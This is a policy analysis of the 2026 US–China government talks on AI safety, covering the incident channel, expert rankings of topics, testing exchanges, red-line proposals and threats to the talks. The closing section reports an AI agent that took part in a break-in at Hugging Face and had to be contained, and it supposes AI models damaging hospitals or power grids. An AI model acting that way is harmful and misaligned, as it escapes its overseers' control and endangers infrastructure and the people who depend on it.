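The 2026 talks involve more powerful officials than the Geneva talks did. Bessent has Trump's authority to negotiate with China, and He Lifeng ranks far above any official China sent to Geneva. Bessent focused on the incident channel during the September talks in New York, according to Berkowitz, and the presidents agreed to it within the week. By contrast, Biden and Xi promised an AI working group in November 2023, and by April 2024 the two governments had made little progress in defining it, according to the Washington think tank CNAS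 (2024).

A standing trade mechanism also brings the same officials together often. The September round was the eighth, whereas the Geneva talks were held only once. But AI talks then have to wait for the next trade round. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Bessent expected in May that AI talks would begin within four to eight weeks. They began about ten weeks after that period ended, as part of the next round of trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) lists He, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as participants, but no AI specialist. Others may have attended without being publicly named.

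The larger risk is that one government makes AI safety depend on a trade concession. Suppose China offers to name a duty desk for AI incidents if the United States extends the tariff truce. Washington agrees, but the truce collapses a year later. China then has a reason to close the desk, even though AI accidents are no less likely. American negotiators could do the same by offering a testing workshop in exchange for soybean purchases and cancelling it when the purchases fall short.

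The trade channel has had many quarrels that could spread in this way. Eight weeks before the September summit, Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) reported that a person familiar with the talks had accused China of continued escalation and warned that it "will have consequences". Reuters reports that the presidents will probably have to settle both the truce and a set of tariff cuts when they meet in Miami. That will leave them less time to discuss AI.

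Chip controls are the most obvious source of US leverage, because they limit how fast China can train and run models. Bessent has said that China listens to the United States on AI safety because the United States is ahead, while other experts worry that tighter controls could antagonise China and endanger the talks, according to Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*. In November, Commerce tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including for Chinese users who rent computing power abroad, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The meeting still went ahead, and Bessent returned with the understanding on military AI, which he insisted had nothing to do with competition.

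There is no public evidence that either side has traded a safety measure for a concession on tariffs or chips, though outsiders would probably not see such a trade.

### Would the proposed remedies work?

Godek and Elmgren want appointed representatives to lead a coordinating group. China already has an official with a suitable title, the head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, who is also its coordinator for AI affairs. Sun Xiaobo, who has held both posts, co-chaired China's AI dialogue with Britain. But the ministry cannot give orders to the Cyberspace Administration or the military. Asia Society suggests that the American focal point could be a new White House AI adviser who can deal with both industry and the agencies. The adviser would need Trump's trust more than technical knowledge, as the four-day tenure at CAISI shows.

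It might work better if Bessent and He each appointed a deputy for AI. The deputies could use their superiors' authority to bring in the right agencies and, unlike a Treasury secretary, would have time for details. A vice-chair of China's planning commission would suit the Chinese role, because the commission already coordinates AI policy and has ties to He. The risk of bargaining over tariffs would remain, and Bessent's successor might drop the arrangement.

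Sheehan proposes a mixed delegation, with He Lifeng opposite Bessent and the planning commission or the Foreign Ministry as the working lead. The Cyberspace Administration could then head a group on testing. The Geneva talks show that bringing many agencies is not enough, because the lead agency still decides what they discuss. A written agenda that gives the Cyberspace Administration its own session would help. US officials would also have to engage, but Asia Society found that by mid-2026 officials including CAISI's had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety experts.

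Technical subgroups come closest to giving engineers a counterpart they can call. MacCarthy and Schonander want lasting ties between specialists in the main agencies of both governments. They think more ambitious ideas, such as joint red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, are beyond what the next phase can deliver. For testing, CAISI could meet the AI safety working group of TC260, the standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China. Sheehan expects that group to become important in how China deals with frontier risks. Both bodies write technical guidance, so they would have plenty to discuss, and the Chinese participants would be close to the agency that can turn guidance into rules.

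Engineers on either side would still need permission to speak. A Chinese official would be taking a risk by speaking to Americans without clearance, and CAISI's staff work for the department that restricts China's access to chips. The coordinators would therefore have to say in advance which subjects the subgroup may discuss without further approval. They could also schedule the subgroup's meetings separately from the trade talks, so that postponing a tariff round would not automatically postpone a workshop.

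For handling incidents, Elmgren and Koh borrow from the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, where a State Department official is director and a senior military officer is deputy. Their AI version would have a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI. That puts diplomatic and technical knowledge in one office but leaves out the military officer. A second deputy from the Pentagon would be useful when the first report concerns a drone or an unexplained intrusion into a military network. China would also need a military liaison, and the Central Military Commission would have to approve one.

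Some remedies would change the agencies. The War on the Rocks article calls for a security review agency set up by law, which would give American testers some of the authority they lack. Congress would have to pass that law, so the agency could not help with measures due within months. Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push Beijing to concentrate testing in a smaller group of CnAISDA's members and give those members real power. Chinese leaders would then have to choose among rival institutions, which they avoided doing when they created the association.

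## Which proposals have the most support, and in what order they could come

Few officials in either government could carry out any of these measures, so Washington and Beijing cannot start them all at once. American and Chinese experts largely agree that talks should cover the misuse of AI by terrorists or criminals early on. They disagree much more about what the talks should produce.

### What 13 experts told a former diplomat

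Shortly before the September summit, Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat now a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, asked 13 experts to rate 12 possible topics for the official dialogue. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in US–China dialogues under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six work on AI safety or take part in Track 2 talks. Each expert rated every topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. Feasibility meant the chance that official talks would lead to meaningful progress, and value meant how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

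Four topics did best on the two scales combined:

- AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Kimmel's explanation for the first three is that specialists can discuss them as technical problems and the two governments mostly want the same thing. Loss of control is not among the four. However, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), three Americans who went to China in April to discuss it, write in *Ahead of Beijing* that they came back convinced there was a basis for structured talks.

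The former officials were much more pessimistic than the Track 2 group and gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already agreed to a one-sentence statement. The other was using new models to repair flaws in open-source software, which both countries use throughout their networks. A repair helps everyone who installs it, but whoever finds the flaw first can also use it to attack. Anthropic's programme for hardening software with Mythos has grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries but includes no Chinese institution. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Paul Triolo's view that giving Chinese institutions access to such models is now "politically radioactive" in Washington. American engineers could still publish repairs for Chinese users to install without any dialogue.

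The presidents announced the incident channel the same month, but it was not one of those two topics. This does not necessarily mean the former officials were wrong about it, since Kimmel asked about meaningful progress rather than announcements.

### How much weight the ratings can bear

Kimmel found the 13 experts through professional connections and referrals, so they are not a random sample of anyone. The numbers are also small. Suppose that experts' ratings of a topic typically differ from their group's average by about one point. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' averages is then

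√(1/7 + 1/6) ≈ 0.56

The groups' ratings on a single topic would have to differ by more than one point on the five-point scale before chance became an unlikely explanation. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every topic, which is stronger evidence of a real difference than the gap on any one topic. But the same six people gave all those ratings, so one or two habitual optimists could have raised the group's results across all topics.

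The gap between the groups is still informative because it reflects their different experience. Former officials remember talks that collapsed over Taiwan or a Chinese balloon. Track 2 participants mostly meet the Chinese experts who most want to cooperate, and those experts may not speak for the ministries. If they don't, the officials' lower ratings are a better guide to what governments will do, though the Track 2 ratings are still more useful for deciding what governments could discuss.

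The panel also rated broad subjects rather than specific measures. "Nuclear risk" could mean another sentence in a summit statement or a detailed rule on early warning, which differ greatly in difficulty. Seven of the 13 panelists had negotiated for the United States, so their feasibility ratings reflect what Americans think Beijing would accept.

Kimmel took some of the topics from Siddiqui and colleagues, who in 2025 looked for common ground by comparing more than 40 American and Chinese documents rather than by surveying people. They read government policies and companies' own rules in the original languages, and sorted the contents by the risks described and the ways of governing AI favoured, using categories adapted from an archive of AI rules called AGORA. They found strong or moderate overlap in worries about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems, in support for consulting many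 groups, and in the idea that AI can itself improve safety.

These subjects are much tamer than the ones Kimmel's panel preferred, partly because governments write most of their AI rules for products that people already use, few of which involve biological weapons. The comparison shows what each side has written in its domestic documents, but not whether either would discuss the subject with a rival. The word "reliable" may also mean different things in two documents that both use it to describe the AI they want.

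### What Chinese experts put on their lists

No comparable Chinese ratings appear to be public, but several Chinese scholars have published lists. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, published in September, Xiao (2026) put misuse by non-state actors first because it offers the clearest chance for early cooperation, starting with cyberattacks and biology. The two governments could name types of infrastructure that nobody should attack, or draw up a voluntary "negative list" of unacceptable uses of AI in hacking. Xiao put malfunctions second, with a joint technical group to compare testing methods and release practices. She put systemic risks, such as harm to children and lost jobs, last, but she thinks they may be the least politically sensitive subject and so the easiest place to show goodwill.

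The lists in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* overlap with Xiao's. Like Xiao, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University lists incident communication and model evaluation. Cai and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua both include nuclear command and loss of control, and Sun adds misuse by terrorists. China Daily quotes a speaker named Teng, who lists almost the same proposals as Xiao and calls cooperation "responsible self-protection". None of these lists includes a promise about state biological weapons programmes.

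Proposals on non-state misuse therefore have the broadest support on paper, though some of the agreement is less independent than it looks. Xiao and Sun both work at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has held 14 rounds of Track 2 talks on AI with Brookings since October 2019, and MacCarthy and Schonander published their short list at Brookings. People who have discussed a subject together for seven years tend to produce similar lists. The overlap doesn't make the lists wrong, and it may be the talks' best achievement, but it shouldn't be counted as several independent endorsements.

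### Are the talks a negotiation?

American experts who agree on the subjects still disagree about what the two governments should do about them. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander argued that Chris McGuire and Paul Triolo expect too much of the next phase. They cited McGuire's desire for agreements that limit both countries' AI and, in Triolo's case, a proposed crisis mechanism with red lines.

McGuire thinks Chinese leaders fear falling further behind the United States far more than they fear terrorists using chatbots, so they will treat any limit on their models as a trap and any dialogue as a chance to get technology. They also lack an experience like the Cuban missile crisis, which frightened Washington and Moscow into signing the hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests within nine months. To change Beijing's calculation, McGuire would close the gaps in American chip controls.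 He thinks this could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. If China were that far behind and afraid of what American models could do to it, it would gain from a deal that put even modest limits on the United States, and it would expect the Americans to catch it if it cheated.

This is not an agenda for the next meeting, though MacCarthy and Schonander make it sound like one. McGuire calls an effective agreement "unattainable" under present conditions and wants the current talks to stay narrowly focused on safety and exclude export controls. His position on the next phase is close to his critics', but unlike them, he wants to restrict China's chip supply at the same time so that a real negotiation becomes possible later.

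The plan depends on a lead that the United States has had trouble keeping. According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 15% behind on benchmark scores early in 2026, 9% behind in May and 3% behind in October. McGuire could fairly answer that nobody has tried the controls he has in mind. The problem of verification is harder to answer. He says that nobody could verify an agreement today but expects superior American models to expose cheating later, and no such tool exists yet. He also simplifies the history a little, because rivals can take modest steps before a disaster. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, four years before the Cuban crisis and without a treaty. The pause lasted almost three years, until Moscow ended it.

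Triolo doesn't expect arms control either. As MacCarthy and Schonander describe the idea, the dialogue could set up a crisis mechanism in which the two governments define red lines for AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. A warning means more when both sides have already agreed on what is intolerable. A duty officer who knows that an AI agent inside a power grid crosses a red line can alert a minister without first debating whether it does. But Washington already accuses Chinese companies of model theft, so the first session on red lines could become a dispute over who had crossed them. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* assigned the search for consensus on red lines to unofficial talks, where a failed draft wouldn't embarrass anyone.

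MacCarthy and Schonander propose that specialists from the main agencies meet often to share what they know about a few risks: hacking, weapons, and failures such as defective code that could damage infrastructure. The two sides would not negotiate, and neither would adopt a safeguard in return for the other's promise to adopt one. Red lines and release rules might follow once the two sides had some confidence in each other. MacCarthy and Schonander offer the 2024 nuclear statement as a model, saying that each leader already meant to keep humans in charge and that officials negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. That account is hard to reconcile with Jake Sullivan's recollection that the sentence took more than a year to agree. If even a promise that required neither leader to change plans needed so much bargaining, it may be harder than they hope to keep negotiation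 out of an exchange of views.

The incident channel that the presidents announced in September falls between these positions. It includes most of Triolo's mechanism but not the red lines, and it is compatible with the modest exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander want, since they allow for urgent contact between meetings. It does not limit anyone's models. R Street had feared that finance ministries would produce formal frameworks and measurable commitments because these look good at summits. Finance officials led the talks but produced neither.

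### The conditions that Chinese experts attach

Xiao's demands are mostly closer to those of MacCarthy and Schonander than to McGuire's. She wants Washington to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions right before a round of talks, whereas McGuire wants to combine pressure with talks. She also criticises her own side, saying Beijing has not publicly set out an agenda and has let the Americans write most of it.

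Cai says the exchange must be mutual, stay within a limited set of high-risk issues, and not become a closed club of a few technological powers. She is especially wary of AI security becoming an "all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange. Her fear is widely shared. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China, according to a column in Jewish World Review. Xi said in July that countries should not overstretch "the national security concept". McGuire's article helps explain why Chinese officials would suspect that safety talks are meant to contain China, because it describes the talks and a campaign to hold China back as parts of one plan.

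When a reporter asked on 28 September whether the bilateral dialogue was enough for governing AI worldwide, China's Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Analysts at Fudan University expect a shared understanding of bottom lines and a lasting dialogue, but no immediate breakthroughs. Matt Sheehan hoped for roughly the same at Brookings in October, something "short of cooperation" but better than unbridled competition.

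### The measures side by side

The table applies the five questions from the start to each measure, in the form that the two governments could most plausibly adopt soon.

| Measure | What does each side promise? | Who would do it? | What does it give up or reveal? | How would anyone notice a breach? | What would change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use | People decide whether to use nuclear weapons | The leaders and their nuclear forces | Almost nothing | Outsiders probably would not | Little, unless it also covers early warning |
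| Human involvement in major military action | No major operation without a person involved | The Pentagon and the Central Military Commission | Some freedom to let weapons fight on when jammed | Perhaps after a clash, from wreckage or leaks | Potentially a lot, if either military writes rules |
| Incident channel | A quick warning of serious AI incidents | Foreign ministries with technical agencies | Embarrassing facts about its own accidents | Test messages go unanswered, or an accident surfaces without a warning | Fewer accidents mistaken for attacks |
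| Exchange on testing | To compare published methods and perhaps test one open-weight model | CAISI and Chinese testing laboratories | Little, unless testers share ways to raise a score | Meetings stop; a withheld method would not show | Better tests in each country |
| Acknowledgment of loss of control | To say that it could happen and study it together | The leaders' offices and foreign ministries | An admission about its own companies' models | No joint work follows | Officials get permission to work on it |
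| Statement on AI and biological weapons | To apply the existing ban to AI | Two foreign ministries | Nothing | A defector or a leak | Almost nothing |
| Matching delay before publishing open weights | To hold a powerful model back for two weeks of tests | Developers, under each country's own rules | Two weeks of sales and publicity | Anyone can compare two dates | More time to find dangers, if the tests are good |

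The nuclear promise, the biological statement and an exchange of published testing methods are the easiest proposals. They require each government to reveal little or nothing. Each builds on something both governments already have: a treaty, published guidance or a leader's wish to keep control of the launch decision. Existing offices can do the work, although the two countries' testing offices aren't close counterparts.

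The proposals differ in value. Nobody could tell whether a government was keeping the nuclear or biological promise, and neither promise would change much even if it were kept. An exchange on testing can help immediately, because an engineer who learns that a scoring rule is wrong can fix it whatever either government decides next. The exchange is also the proposal most vulnerable to a dispute, since workshops may be cancelled when relations worsen, while a published statement can stay online.

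By the same standards, the incident channel should be hard to agree on, because officials would have to admit accidents. The presidents agreed to it anyway, since promising to set up a channel is about as easy as making the nuclear statement was, and considerably easier than running one.

### Statement, channel or workshop first

Analysts have proposed three different starting points, and each has a reason for its choice.

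Those who would start with a leaders' statement think officials will not act until their leader has spoken. A column on the conservative website Townhall, published just before the May summit, proposed a single sentence acknowledging shared AI risk, plus one official on each side with the authority to work out the rest. Leaders have acted on a similar proposal before. After Biden and Xi promised AI talks in November 2023, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* recommended an early agreement on keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches, and the two presidents reached one within a year. Camp and Bachman would use that agreement as the basis for an official dialogue on military AI, which has yet to begin.

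Others would start with the channel, because it has to exist before a crisis. The IAPS papers take this view, and Elmgren and Koh call incident notification "a relatively achievable goal". Kyle Chan proposes that the two sides share limited information about incidents, some of it already public, before negotiating what each must disclose. Xiao suggests designating emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, an arrangement that could grow into a proper crisis mechanism. But an article in the online journal China-US Focus calls an AI hotline "of questionable value", given the record of earlier US–China crisis lines, and predicts that the most productive talks will remain unofficial.

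Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander would begin with technical exchange. Tech Policy Press published a similar plan, in which officials share information about risks without expecting an agreement at this stage. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* argues that states almost never begin with a comprehensive regime for a new technology, and cites civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance. Disease surveillance fits well, since governments argued for four decades before agreeing on a narrow convention about cholera in 1892. Aviation fits less well, because governments signed a broad convention with its own international commission in 1919, when airlines barely existed.

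### What happened when announcements came first

The record from 2024 to 2026 counts against all three sequences, because each one's first step was announced but the procedure for it did not follow. The nuclear sentence has been public for two years, with no known rule or definition to accompany it. The incident channel still had no published staffing or threshold in mid-November, according to EconoTimes. Bessent spoke in November of exchanging testing practices, but no meeting on the subject is publicly known.

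It is too early to call the incident channel a failure. The new trade council, with two strong ministries pushing it, first met about six months after the May summit. At that pace, the channel would start work in late March 2027. If neither government has named an office by then, the delay will be harder to excuse.

The case for beginning with a general statement has also weakened since May. Such a statement was mainly meant to give officials permission to talk, especially in China, where Chan says a "green light from the top" matters. The presidents gave that permission in September when they created a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Another statement that AI is risky would add little compared with one that settled something specific, such as what the Shenzhen understanding on military AI covers.

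Insisting on any strict order would delay the later measures. Suppose the two governments have a 50% chance of settling a given measure each time they take it up at a summit. If they must settle a statement before a channel, and a channel before a technical exchange, the exchange has a 0.5³ = 12.5% chance of being in place after three summits. If officials work on the exchange from the start, the chance is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. The 50% figure is invented. Success on one measure probably makes the next one easier, but that effect would have to narrow the gap a great deal before waiting made sense.

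So a step should wait only if it cannot work without another one. Duty officers can't apply a threshold for alerts until both sides have defined an incident. Two laboratories can't share a warning level for dangerous abilities until they score tests in the same way. Most of the rest can proceed at once:

1. **At Miami, or within weeks of it.** The two governments publish one sentence on human control in military decisions, and each names an official and an office for AI incidents. The contacts start exchanging test messages, with no agreed definition of an incident.
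2. **In the first months of 2027.** Engineers meet, perhaps in a third country, to compare published testing methods and settle basic terms in both languages.
3. **By the middle of the year.** The contacts use those terms to write a threshold and a form for alerts. Two teams test the same old open-weight model.
4. **After that.** The leaders acknowledge the danger of losing control of AI and refer to a test that both countries already run. A text on biological weapons could follow once each government has written rules for its own defence laboratories.

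Either government can set rules for its own warning systems or its own companies at any time, without waiting for the other.

Naming an official comes first because nearly everyone asks for it. Townhall's columnist wants a designated counterpart, Xiao wants contact points, and Godek and Elmgren want appointed representatives, though they disagree about what those people should do. It is also easy to check whether each government has given the other a name and phone number.

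### What could upset the order

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the presidents plan to meet in Miami in mid-December, the new Congress takes office in January, and the trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see the new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and Washington's changing politics as tests of the whole US–China relationship.

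**Chips.** The restrictions of 16 November broke Xiao's rule against new measures just before talks. Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, expected them to be an issue at the Shenzhen summit, along with the scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang had just resigned over an affair involving an alleged Chinese spy. Trump and Xi still met for an hour and praised each other warmly, so new controls evidently don't have to stop a leaders' meeting. They are more likely to take over the agenda of a technical meeting, as they did in Geneva in 2024. The Nvidia affair may harm the workshops more than the controls will, because it gives security officials a new reason to keep American and Chinese engineers apart.

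Democrats will control both houses of Congress. Congress has no vote on a political commitment, so it could not stop a sentence agreed in Miami or a duty desk that the State Department already has the staff to run. It can, however, summon officials to hearings, forbid agencies to spend money on meetings with China, and write chip controls into law. MacCarthy and Schonander report that members were already seeking tighter limits on sales to China and on the use of American technology in data centres in third countries. Such a law would leave Bessent less room to bargain. That might help, because if no official could offer chips, Chinese negotiators would have less reason to treat safety as a way of getting them.

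The AI talks take place inside the trade consultations, so if the trade truce lapses and either side cancels the next round, the AI session will probably be cancelled too. If negotiators instead need another round to extend the truce, the AI officials will have a date to meet. Even a friendly round could leave little time for AI. George Chen of The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chips and that both governments may prefer to show quick results.

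**A serious incident.** The effect of a large AI accident is the hardest to predict, because it could make the channel the first agreement or prevent it from being set up. In McGuire's example, the Cuban missile crisis led to agreements within nine months. After the embassy bombing in 1999 and the collision near Hainan in 2001, phone calls went unanswered. Both leaders feared the same catastrophe in the Cuban crisis, while in the other two cases Chinese citizens had died and Beijing blamed the United States.

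The break-in at Hugging Face in July frightened people in both countries without setting them against each other. According to Xiao, the victims contained OpenAI's agent with help from an open-source model made by the Chinese company Z.ai, and two months later the governments agreed on the channel. It would be a very different test if an American model damaged a Chinese hospital, or a Chinese model damaged an American power station. Neither side has assigned anyone to make the first call.
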